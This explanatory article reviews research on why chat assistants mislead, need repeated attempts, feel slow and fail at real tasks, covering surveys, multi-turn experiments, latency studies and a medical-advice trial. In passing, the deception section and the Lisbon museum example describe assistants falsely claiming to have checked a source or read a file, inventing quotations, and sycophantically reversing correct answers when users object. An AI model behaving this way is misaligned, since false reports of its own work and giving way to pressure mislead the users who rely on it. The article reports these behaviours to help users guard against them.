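Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the UK and the US and interviewed 12 of them in January and February 2024. They recruited only people who had received replies they considered deceptive, so the results describe these experiences but don't show how common they are among all users.

| Kind of deceptive reply encountered | Share of 220 users |
|---|---|
| Oversimplified | 53.6% |
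| Outdated | 47.3% |
| Factually inaccurate | 39.5% |
| Misleading in its implications | 26.8% |
| Fabricated story | 16.4% |

The researchers supplied these categories, and their idea of deception is broad enough to include oversimplified answers, which few people would call lies. The list omits sycophancy and false claims about completed actions, perhaps because it drew on earlier research into fake news, where neither can occur.

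Half the respondents held ChatGPT's designers responsible for misleading answers, while 21% blamed ChatGPT itself and 10% blamed users. In the interviews, nine of the 12 participants stressed that ChatGPT isn't conscious and so doesn't deceive intentionally. One of them said, "It hasn't lied to me," and attributed its misleading answers to incompetence.

Many respondents still changed their habits after a deceptive reply. While 54.1% carried on using ChatGPT as before, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% gave it up. Eight of the 12 interviewees cut back on the particular task where it had misled them. This is a sensible response to an unreliable tool, whether or not people think the tool lied.

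### Why the distinction matters to a user

A traveller in Lisbon might arrive at a museum on Monday because an assistant said it was open, and find it closed. The assistant may have relied on old opening hours. It may have claimed to check the museum's website without doing so, or explained convincingly that all the city's museums open on Mondays. Or it may have first said "closed" and then changed its answer when the traveller objected. The traveller loses the morning in every case, but would have needed a different precaution against each error.

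The best protection against an honest error is an outside source, in this case the museum's own website. Asking the assistant whether it is sure helps only if it has some sign that the answer is doubtful. When the assistant reports that it has completed work, the user should ask for evidence, such as the link, the sentence quoted from the file or the output of the program. The user should also check that the quotation is really in the file, since a model that falsely claims to have read a file can also make up a quotation from it. It helps to make failure an acceptable answer, for example by adding "if you can't open the file, say so" and by not insisting on a bare number.

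An assistant's explanation is useful when the user can check it without having to trust the assistant. If an assistant shows each step of a calculation and every step is right, the result is right even if the assistant computed it in some other way. If the explanation only describes how the assistant weighed the options, the user can't check it, so it gives them no more reason to believe the answer.

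To guard against sycophancy, users have to watch their wording. "Is this museum open on Mondays?" reveals less about the answer the user expects than "It's open on Mondays, isn't it?", and a writer who wants an honest opinion of a draft can present it as someone else's. When the assistant changes its answer after an objection, the user should ask what new fact justifies the change and look that fact up.

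## Why does it take several attempts to get what was asked for?

People often have to correct a chat assistant, reword a request or start again before they get what they wanted. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens and why, using 249,834 conversations with Claude on its website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. It reports friction in 49.7% of them.

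Friction is any event in a conversation that slows or blocks the user's progress towards a goal. It includes wrong answers, but also vague requests and rounds of clarification that end well, so the 49.7% figure isn't a failure rate.

| Where the friction began | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| An unclear request that the model then misread | 42.0% |
| The model | 38.6% |
| The user | 19.4% |

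Among conversations with friction, an unclear request contributed to the problem in 61%, and Claude contributed in 81%. Both figures include the 42% in which the user left something out and Claude guessed wrong.

Most of the friction that began with the model came from things it couldn't do. Hallucination accounted for only 8.3% of all friction, or about 4% of all conversations, but a false statement that the user believes causes no visible friction.

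The Stanford researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions for Clio, an Anthropic tool in which a language model reads each conversation, answers the questions and groups similar answers. Anthropic gave them only the totals for each group. To test each question, they compared a model's labels with their own on ten conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The labels agreed 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the questions until all the labels matched. This is a weak test, because a question adjusted to fit ten examples may still mislabel many others. The data also come from one company's assistant over 15 days, so "about half" is a fairer summary than a figure with decimal places.

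### Requests that leave something out

An underspecified request leaves out information needed to do what the user wants. Most requests to Claude were fairly vague. On a precision scale of 1 to 6, the most common rating was 2 and the average was 2.74.

Suppose a user types "Plan three nights in Lisbon" without giving the month, the budget, the number of travellers or their interests. If the assistant has a 70% chance of guessing each detail correctly, it has a 24% chance (0.7 to the power of 4) of getting all four right. About three in four first answers would then get at least one detail wrong, however accurate the assistant's information about Lisbon.

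Users can't always avoid repeated attempts by writing longer requests, because they may not know what they want until they see a draft. If a traveller learns from the first plan that they hate early starts, that attempt was useful. People also put more work into conversations that matter to them. Conversations about high-stakes tasks, such as contracts, averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for tasks with no lasting consequences.

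Complicated requests are more likely to need repeating. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, studied more than 84,000 conversations about money and health from the second half of 2025, nearly all of them with ChatGPT. Their software flagged a message as a repeat if it closely resembled an earlier one. In conversations about money, complex research was associated with slightly more than twice the odds of a repeat. If 10% of comparable conversations without it contained a repeat, about 19% of those with it would. Longer replies weren't consistently linked to more repeats, so asking for shorter ones may not help.

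### What users do next

In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, the user tried to fix the problem. In about half, they made what Shao and colleagues call a repair, such as correcting Claude or pasting in a missing document. In 22.3%, they tried a different version of the same request. Pasting in a document isn't feedback on the reply, so these figures don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that fewer than 4% of ChatGPT conversations contain any feedback.

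Clio labelled friction as productive if it led to clarification, learning or a better result. Some responses ended productively much more often than others:

| What the user did | Productive outcomes |
|---|---|
| Challenged Claude's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for something simpler | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Asked questions to clear up a possible misunderstanding | 67.1% |
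| All repairs together | 61.8% |

Rewording a request worked less well than correcting the model. When users reworded a request, 19.8% of the conversations ended unproductively, and the figure was 40.4% when they reworded it after an image was removed. Unlike a correction, a paraphrase often gives the model no new information.

A good deal of the friction was therefore useful. Repairs alone led to productive outcomes in about 31% of the conversations with friction (61.8% of 49.7%). Friction was common and often productive in debugging, brand design and music-making, where people expect to go through several versions.

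But these figures don't show that challenging Claude's reasoning causes better results. Someone who can find a flaw in an argument probably knows the subject and would have done better anyway. The labels may also make this approach look more successful than it is. If a user wrongly objects and Claude gives in, the transcript looks as if they solved a problem together.

People seem to learn these techniques mostly by trial and error. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates. They call the skill "repair literacy" and argue that it is rarely taught and comes with use. If so, newcomers have the most trouble just when they are deciding whether the tool is any good.

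### How an early answer gets in the way

Adding the missing information later doesn't always work, because by then the conversation contains the model's earlier guesses. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect using 600 requests from existing tests of skills such as programming, arithmetic and summarising. Each request was split into pieces, and another language model played the user, revealing at most one piece per message.

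Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was about 90% when a model received the whole request at once and 65% when it received the request in pieces over several messages. GPT-4.1 wrote correct database queries 93% of the time with the whole request and 46% with the pieces. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message did about 95% as well as with the original wording, so splitting the requests hadn't removed anything important.

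One of the arithmetic problems shows what can go wrong. The user asks how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. With those numbers, the answer is 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. Then the user mentions that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which is 8 an hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours.

By now the context contains the answer "3 hours" and perhaps a paragraph explaining it. If the model starts again from the facts, it will get 5 hours. But it might instead adjust its old answer, calculating that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them, for a total of 4.2 hours. This looks like a sensible correction, but it is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra time.

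Laban and colleagues found four behaviors that contribute to the problem. Models answer before they have enough information, and rely too much on their earlier answers. They give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. They also write long replies full of assumptions, which they may later treat as things the user said. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, so they could contain more assumptions.

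The researchers ran each conversation ten times and separated two kinds of decline:

aptitude = 90th-percentile score

unreliability = 90th-percentile score − 10th-percentile score

Aptitude is roughly how well a model does on its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. Suppose a model's summaries score between 80 and 90 when it gets the whole request at once, and between 35 and 85 when it gets the request in pieces. If we treat those limits as the low and high percentiles, its aptitude falls only from 90 to 85, but its unreliability rises from 10 to 50.

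In the experiment, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could still do most of the tasks, but success depended much more on luck. The definition of aptitude makes its loss look small, because on a task that is simply right or wrong, a model needs only about two successes in ten runs to get full marks.

The simulated users differed from real ones in ways that could bias the result in either direction. They eventually revealed everything, which real users may not do, but they also kept supplying the next piece of information after a wrong answer, when a person might have said "No, that's wrong". Splitting a request into as many as eight pieces is also artificial, although two pieces were enough to cause the problem in a smaller test with two models.

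The effect also depends on the task. Two models translated a document no worse when they received it two sentences at a time than when they received it whole, because later sentences rarely change the translation of earlier ones. A user can therefore safely ask an assistant to correct ten separate emails in one chat. The effect is greatest when each new detail changes the whole answer, as when a lower budget changes an entire travel plan.

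### Newer models and their own earlier replies

All the models in that experiment are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, lost 13.7 points out of 100 when requests came in pieces. Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-4o lost 19.3. Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's, but still large enough for users to notice. Grok had the highest score with complete requests but not the smallest loss, so a model's results on ordinary tests don't show how well it will perform in a conversation.

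To find out how much a model's earlier replies contribute to the problem, Li and colleagues edited finished conversations. They kept all the user's messages but replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged". Then the same model wrote the final reply again.

| Original result | Conversations | Result after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 595 | 50.9% became right |
| Right | 1,329 | 14.7% became wrong |

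The overall success rate on these tasks rose from 69% to 75%. Some of the changes must be luck, because when the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential edits from a related test, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. But luck alone would not explain the overall gain, and neither would the shorter context. The gain was almost the same when the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each reply was as long as the original.

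Removing earlier replies doesn't always help. It raised scores by 22 points on tasks that required writing commands for other software, but lowered them by 13 points on programming tasks, probably because an earlier draft of a program is often worth building on. DeepSeek V3.2 also did worse without its earlier replies.

In a further test, the researchers replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. But a reply's position in the conversation was a poor guide to whether replacing it would help, so users have no simple rule for finding the harmful reply.

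For some models and tasks, answer quality drops much less when a question comes in pieces. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models on questions that required combining facts from several documents. Splitting up the questions lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average, compared with the 39% that Laban and colleagues found with their tasks. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, lost 0.7 points out of 100, while Luna lost 5.4. Llama-3.3-70B scored about five points higher than Gemma on complete questions but lost that lead in conversation.

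Even Gemma, whose average stayed steady, became less consistent, as the gap between its good and bad runs nearly doubled. Its users would get equally good answers on average, but each would be less sure of getting a good one. Neither of these 2026 studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so they don't show how much the problem affects the strongest models.

Handa and Azad also found that the average loss grew from 11.7% to 16.3% when the software searched with only the user's latest message. A message such as "and it was made by the same person" is a poor search query on its own. But even when the software found every document it needed, the models scored 11.6 points lower in conversation than with a complete question.

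### When later questions are harder

Replies can also get worse during a conversation because the questions get harder. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on real exchanges between patients and doctors from a Reddit forum. Each model answered the patients' messages in order, and another model compared the replies with the doctors'. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions and 59.0 on their third. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72.3 to 47.3.

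The researchers then replaced the models' earlier replies with the doctors' own. If the models' earlier mistakes had caused the decline, this should have raised their scores, but GPT-5's score on the third question dropped further, to 50.0, and Claude Haiku's rose only to 50.8. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from the questions themselves. For example, a patient may first ask what a rash could be, then ask in the third question whether to stop a particular drug before an operation.

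This is consistent with the experiments on split requests, which compared the same task in two forms, so its difficulty stayed the same. A patient's follow-up is a new question. The model's earlier replies in a medical conversation may also contain explanations it can build on. A user who gets a poor answer late in a long chat can't assume that a fresh chat would give a better one.

### What helps

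The simplest remedy is to put everything in one message. Laban and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on four kinds of task:

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All the pieces as a list, in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
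| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

Restating everything at the end of the same chat recovered about half of the loss. Repeating the earlier details in every message helped less, particularly with GPT-4o. In Handa and Azad's tests of document-search systems, restating everything removed all of the loss for some systems and only part of it for others.

Starting a new chat should help more. In the second and last rows of the table, the model gets the same list of requirements, but in the last row the list follows an unsuccessful conversation. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in that case, and GPT-4o mini 18 points lower. The researchers didn't test what happens when a frustrated user moves to a new chat, but these gaps are a reasonable estimate of how much the old conversation lowers the score. The researchers suggest asking the assistant to summarize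 everything the user has told it so far, and pasting the summary into a new chat. The user should check the summary first, because it may include the assistant's own assumptions.

If the old chat produced something good, such as a working program or a paragraph the user likes, it makes sense to copy that into the new chat too. Deleting earlier code did harm in Li and colleagues' study, which suggests that throwing everything away is risky. Claude's users restarted within a chat in only 0.8% of the conversations with friction, but Clio couldn't measure how many opened a new chat.

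Very long chats can also lose details, because some systems replace older parts with a summary when the conversation no longer fits in the model's context. *MIRAGE* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions about charts and screenshots from earlier in a conversation. Making the models look up the original helped some of them identify the right source in a long conversation, but not after the system had condensed it. The models could still give plausible answers when they had lost access to the evidence, so uploading the file again is safer than asking the assistant to remember it.

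An assistant could also prevent many failed attempts by asking questions before it starts. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how long it takes to answer, how likely a guess is to be wrong and how much time a wrong guess wastes. Asking saves time when

time to answer the question < chance of a wrong guess × time lost to a wrong guess

Suppose a user needs 20 seconds to state a budget, and a plan with the wrong budget wastes four minutes. Asking for the budget saves time on average if the assistant would guess wrong more than one time in twelve. Guessing is usually better for a birthday poem, which takes ten seconds to read and replace.

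Laban and colleagues did not encourage the models to ask questions, because they wanted to observe default behaviour and say that such instructions would probably have changed it. The "Acknowledged" experiment roughly shows how much waiting could help, since a model that only asks questions until it has all the facts leaves no premature answers in the context. The rise from 69% to 75% suggests a modest gain from waiting alone. But questions may help more in real use, because the simulated users always revealed every detail in the end, whereas a real user may never mention the budget unless asked.

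Developers can reduce the loss by changing how models are trained or how they use earlier messages, as several studies cited by Li and colleagues have shown. One of these studies rewarded models for abstaining as well as for being right. In the meantime, users can write "Ask me about anything important that I've left out before you start", or ask the assistant to list its assumptions at the top of its reply so they can spot a wrong budget before reading the whole plan.

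## Why does using an assistant feel slow?

An assistant can feel slow because it takes half a minute to start replying, or because the user still has no usable travel plan after half an hour. The first delay is computing time, but users spend most of the half hour writing requests, reading and checking replies, and trying again. A faster model would shorten the wait for each reply, but it might not shorten the whole task much.

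### What happens during the wait

The time to first token is the wait between sending a message and seeing the first piece of the reply. Part of that wait may be spent in a queue, because a server can handle only so many requests at once. The model then has to read its whole context. It can process many tokens at once when reading, so it reads a page much faster than it writes one, but a very long document still adds to the wait.

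Long contexts can also cost more. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI charges developers double the normal input price for requests of more than 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic's price per token stays the same at any length. Prices don't necessarily follow computing costs, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's models slow down more than Anthropic's.

Writing an answer takes time because the model produces tokens one after another, and a reasoning model has to finish its reasoning before it starts the answer. Searching the web adds another delay, and the model may search again if it doesn't find what it needs.

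Suppose a model generates 50 tokens a second and produces 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer. The user waits 2,000 ÷ 50 = 40 seconds before any of the answer appears, then another 10 seconds for it to finish. Without the reasoning, the answer would start almost at once and finish in 10 seconds.

The text appears faster than people read, so those last 10 seconds hardly delay anyone, and only the 40 seconds before them feel like waiting. Fifty tokens a second is about 2,250 words a minute, while someone who reads 240 words a minute needs just over a minute and a half to read the 375-word answer.

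Actual times vary widely with the model and its reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on low as the fastest, at 0.6 minutes per test task. GPT-6.1 Terra on low is next at 1.1 minutes, followed by Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.2 Sol on their low settings. The most capable models in the comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at their highest settings, aren't among those four. Even 0.6 minutes is 36 seconds, though many chat questions need less work than a test task.

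Some small models begin to answer almost instantly, such as Tiny Aya Global (0.19 seconds) and Phi-4 Multimodal (0.44 seconds), but few people would choose either for a hard question. The models that write fastest also aren't always the ones that start soonest. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 wrote the most tokens per second, while North Mini Code and Command A+ had the shortest wait for the first token. A model that writes quickly can still keep people waiting if it reasons at length before it answers.

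### How people react to waiting

Software designers have long used three rough thresholds for response time. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within about 1 second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and after about 10 seconds attention starts to drift. By that standard, a 40-second wait is far too long. But the research behind the thresholds mostly concerned tasks that work the same way every time, such as opening a file, and people may be more patient with a program that seems to be working something out.

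*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 US adults who already used AI assistants at least once a month. Each person was randomly assigned a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every reply. Everyone used GPT-4o, and once a reply began, it always appeared at 25 tokens a second. About half the participants created something, such as a slogan, and the others worked on advice, such as a reply to a friend considering becoming an artist.

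The length of the wait made no measurable difference to how many requests people sent or how often they copied text or started a new chat. Reported frustration was low in every group. Almost a fifth of the people who waited 20 seconds each time said they hadn't noticed any delay.

The wait affected how people rated the replies. On a scale from 1 to 7, replies that began after 2 seconds scored 5.76 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. For usefulness, the 2-second replies scored 6.19 and the 9-second replies 6.44, while the 20-second replies didn't differ reliably from either. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

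The evidence that waiting affected usefulness ratings is weak. Tan and colleagues compared the groups on seven ratings, and even if waiting affected none of them, there would be up to about an 18% chance of seeing a difference this convincing in at least one. The result for thoughtfulness is harder to attribute to chance. Still, the differences are small, and all the groups rated the assistant highly.

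The experiment doesn't show that people are happy to wait 20 seconds in daily life. It didn't include factual look-ups, where people expect the speed of a search engine, and nobody had a deadline. Participants sent only five or six requests each, so the 20-second group spent about two minutes of a 25-minute session waiting. At that delay, someone who sends 50 requests in a working day would wait nearly 17 minutes. The researchers also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was over 20% longer than intended, which made the comparison cleaner but removed some of the irregular delays that may annoy people most.

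Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately slow some replies down, though they warn that this could mislead users about how much work the model has done. The delay would be bad for most users, who would wait longer for the same text. Only five participants described putting the wait to good use.

Real reasoning takes time, but it can improve the answer. When Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code in March 2026, users waited less but got slightly worse results. Whether a slower answer is worth waiting for depends on how much of the user's own time it saves.

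### How the minutes add up

Reading a reply can take longer than waiting for it. The 375-word answer in the example takes the model 50 seconds to produce and a person about 94 seconds to read. A user who only wanted the name of a hotel could have read a 40-word answer in 10 seconds. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, frequent users complained about wordiness almost as often as about slow responses.

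Overlong replies are worse in spoken conversation, because a listener can't skim. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) collected 776 ratings from people who had ten-minute conversations with voice assistants built on seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants complained that the assistants were too wordy. Standard tests of these models don't emphasise wordiness, so a developer who relies on them could easily miss it.

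Reading is only one part of a round, which also includes writing the request, waiting and checking the reply. If the user keeps trying until a reply is good enough, the average total is

expected time = time per round ÷ chance that a round succeeds

If each round has a 50% chance of success, for instance, the user needs two rounds on average, like someone tossing a coin until it lands heads.

Consider two tasks that would each take 10 minutes by hand. The figures are invented, and the only difference in time per round is how long the user needs to read and check the reply:

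| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | 1 min | 1 min |
| Waiting | 0.33 min | 0.33 min |
| Reading and checking | 2 min | 8 min |
| Time per round | 3.33 min | 9.33 min |
| Chance that a round succeeds | 70% | 50% |
| Expected time | 4.8 min | 18.7 min |

The assistant roughly halves the time for one task and nearly doubles it for the other.

Speeding up the model would make little difference to either task. With instant replies, the average would fall only to 4.3 minutes on the easy-to-check task and 18 minutes on the hard-to-check one. A slower model could help more. If extra reasoning lengthened each wait from 20 seconds to a minute but raised the success rate on the hard-to-check task from 50% to 70%, the average would fall from 18.7 minutes to 14.3, though doing the job by hand would still be faster. On the easy-to-check task, the longer wait would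 save time overall only if the success rate rose from 70% to more than 84%. Fast modes therefore suit work that the user can check quickly, such as rewording a sentence.

The formula assumes that each round has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. In reality failures tend to come together, since the model may lack the knowledge or build on its own earlier mistakes. At the extreme, the assistant might always succeed at 70% of the easy-to-check requests and never at the other 30%. A user who tries three times before doing the job by hand would then need 8.3 minutes on average:

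0.7 × 3.33 + 0.3 × (3 × 3.33 + 10) = 8.3

Seven in ten of these users would finish in 3.33 minutes. The other three would need 20 minutes, twice as long as if they had never opened the app, so the two groups would disagree about whether the tool is any good. If users gave up after one failure, the average would fall to 6.3 minutes, because repeated attempts waste time when failures cluster.

Another assumption is that checking catches every error. If the user catches only 40% of the bad replies to the easy-to-check requests, the average time falls to 3.8 minutes, because the user accepts the rest instead of trying again. But about a fifth of the accepted replies are then wrong, so the shorter time does not show that careless checking makes the assistant more productive.

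Users can also fix a flawed reply themselves, which often takes less time than asking the assistant to try again. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how workers decide what to delegate and how much to check, including the option of partial repairs like these. In the model, such repairs reduce the effort of working with AI but hardly change when delegating or checking is worthwhile.

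### What checking costs

People can spend a long time on a short reply and still miss what is wrong with it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people replies of about 200 words on everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, and listed the requirements beside each reply. Each person saw three replies, two of which each broke one requirement. One, for example, proposed a two-week installation when the limit was one week. Half the participants got their replies straight away, while the others first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences.

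| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the reply | 81 s | 55 s |
| Time deciding and requesting changes | 81 s | 60 s |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty replies whose error the person named | 38% | 30% |

Reading 200 words takes 50 seconds at 240 words a minute, so people who had answered questions spent little more time reviewing the reply than it takes to read it once. People who had not answered questions spent a total of 2 minutes and 42 seconds on each reply, yet named the error in fewer than four in ten of the faulty ones. They later said they had spotted half of the errors, so they may have noticed more than they wrote down, but by then the researchers had told them what the errors were.

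Checking should have been easy here, because people only had to compare the reply with a short list on the same screen. False facts are harder to find. In a pilot study with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement, but only one noticed a statement that contradicted its source. But people would probably check more carefully before buying a real lock, because here they weren't spending their own money and the instructions didn't mention errors.

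An assistant can prevent a failed attempt by asking questions before it starts. Participants in the experiment who answered such questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they also checked the replies less, especially on topics the assistant had asked about, even though an assistant can still overlook a requirement after asking questions. They accepted 60% of faulty replies unchanged when the error concerned one of those topics, compared with 43% when it concerned something else.

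Many people check AI output only some of the time. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues asked US adults in May 2025 whether they check it. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 24% said they rarely or never did. One person who didn't check explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) surveyed about 1,000 people, of whom 14 said they always checked a chatbot's answers and 39 said they never did. Looking things up online was among the most common ways to check.

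Checking everything elsewhere can take more time than the assistant saves. In *Rethinking Search* (2025), a small study of university students, those who used only GPT finished their tasks in about 19 minutes on average, while those who used only Google took about 24. Students who used both took 30 minutes but were the most accurate.

But checking doesn't always cancel the gain. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes several experiments in which people searched with less effort using a chatbot than a search engine and did about equally well. In another, people judged the truth of claims faster with a chatbot's help than others did by reading Wikipedia passages, with similar accuracy.

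In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, Wilkins (2026) wrote on the website Futurism in November 2026 that errors were erasing any productivity gains from AI. The claim goes back to *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), an article by Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech. Feigh argues more modestly that the time and effort of checking often offset the gains, and she expressly says that the research doesn't establish a universal "tax".

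Wilkins presents the claim as Feigh's findings, but her article draws on other people's research and reports no new measurements. She links the term "verification burden" to a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems. She also cites a study that found gains in office work and a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. The 19% is the overall effect of using AI, so it includes time spent writing requests and waiting as well as checking.

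Feigh explains why checking is tiring. Writers can usually tell when they are finished, but someone checking a text doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Finding one starts another round of correction and checking, and finding none can feel like wasted effort.

Trade publications make similar claims about particular professions. *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* (Gaetano, 2026) does so for accountants. Company surveys that ask workers how many hours they spend correcting AI can suggest where to look for a problem, but they are poor measurements. Few people record those hours, and the total means little without a record of how long the same work took before.

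Checking takes less time when an assistant indicates which parts of its reply need attention. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which examines AI tools for regulated firms, found that when a tool didn't indicate its confidence, reviewers had to check 100% of its output because they couldn't safely skip anything. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the permitted limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the tool check its own work reduced the share only slightly further, to 44%, and made the tool take 2.3 times as long. It was also the only approach that exceeded the error limit.

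Citations save time only if they are clear and support the text. *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) found that academic researchers had trouble checking replies when the sources were unclear or didn't match the replies. Asking for the exact supporting sentence as well as the link saves time, because finding a sentence on a page takes seconds. Reading the whole page to check the claim may take longer than looking up the answer without the assistant.

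## Why can a capable model still fail to finish a job through a chat window?

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). In October, OpenAI had released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Yet someone can spend an hour working on an insurance claim with a chat assistant and still not have filed it.

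A theorem comes with everything needed to prove it. Similarly, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the organization's standard tasks as self-contained and well specified, with results that software can check. Completing an insurance claim is much easier than either, but most of what it requires is outside the chat window.

### What the chat window leaves to the person

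Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's flight home, and the traveller wants their travel insurance to pay for an extra hotel night. A chat assistant can write a clear account of what happened in a few seconds. But the claim form also asks for a policy number, a booking reference and the amount the airline has already refunded. The traveller has to find these, upload the policy and receipts, copy each answer into the right box and check that the claim is true before signing it. If the form rejects a date or cuts the account off at 300 characters, the model gets this information only if the traveller reports it.

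The traveller also has to know what to ask. Someone who doesn't realise the policy may cover a hotel won't start the conversation.

Unwritten knowledge is harder to supply than files, because people often don't notice that they have it. METR points out that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with a project. It therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. A chat assistant is in much the same position as that new employee, apart from any notes it keeps from past chats. If the traveller turned down a free room that the airline offered by phone, the claim may depend on that call, but no document mentions it.

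### People and models on the same medical cases

The best measurement of how much of a model's ability is lost when people use it comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

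Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that led to that choice. The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

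| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the complete scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with an assistant. If a third of the assistant users' answers included one, about 47% of the control group's did. The assistants made no significant difference to the course of action people chose. Overall, 43% of the choices were right, compared with 56.3% for the models alone and 20% for random guessing.

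On average, the rate of identifying a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points between when the model had the complete scenario and its replies to users, and by at least another 34 points between those replies and the final answer. The larger drop therefore came after the model had named a relevant condition.

The first loss came partly from participants describing their symptoms incompletely. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Vague requests cause trouble in every kind of chat, but here the missing detail could be the one needed to tell a migraine from a haemorrhage.

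The second loss is understandable, because a person without medical training has little basis for choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7% were relevant, hardly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Models that name a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they have all the facts don't lack medical knowledge, but they can still give users bad advice. Two participants in a University of Oxford study described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and one was advised to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The university's announcement, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), therefore has some grounds for attributing the danger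 to the models' tendency to give inaccurate and inconsistent information, but its emphasis could lead readers to expect that a better-informed model would fix the problem.

Nobody in the trial was ill, and a person with an actual headache can notice a new symptom and has a much stronger reason to read the reply carefully. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between people and models, because participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average and a longer list is more likely to include a right one. That possible bias doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, whose members answered the same question.

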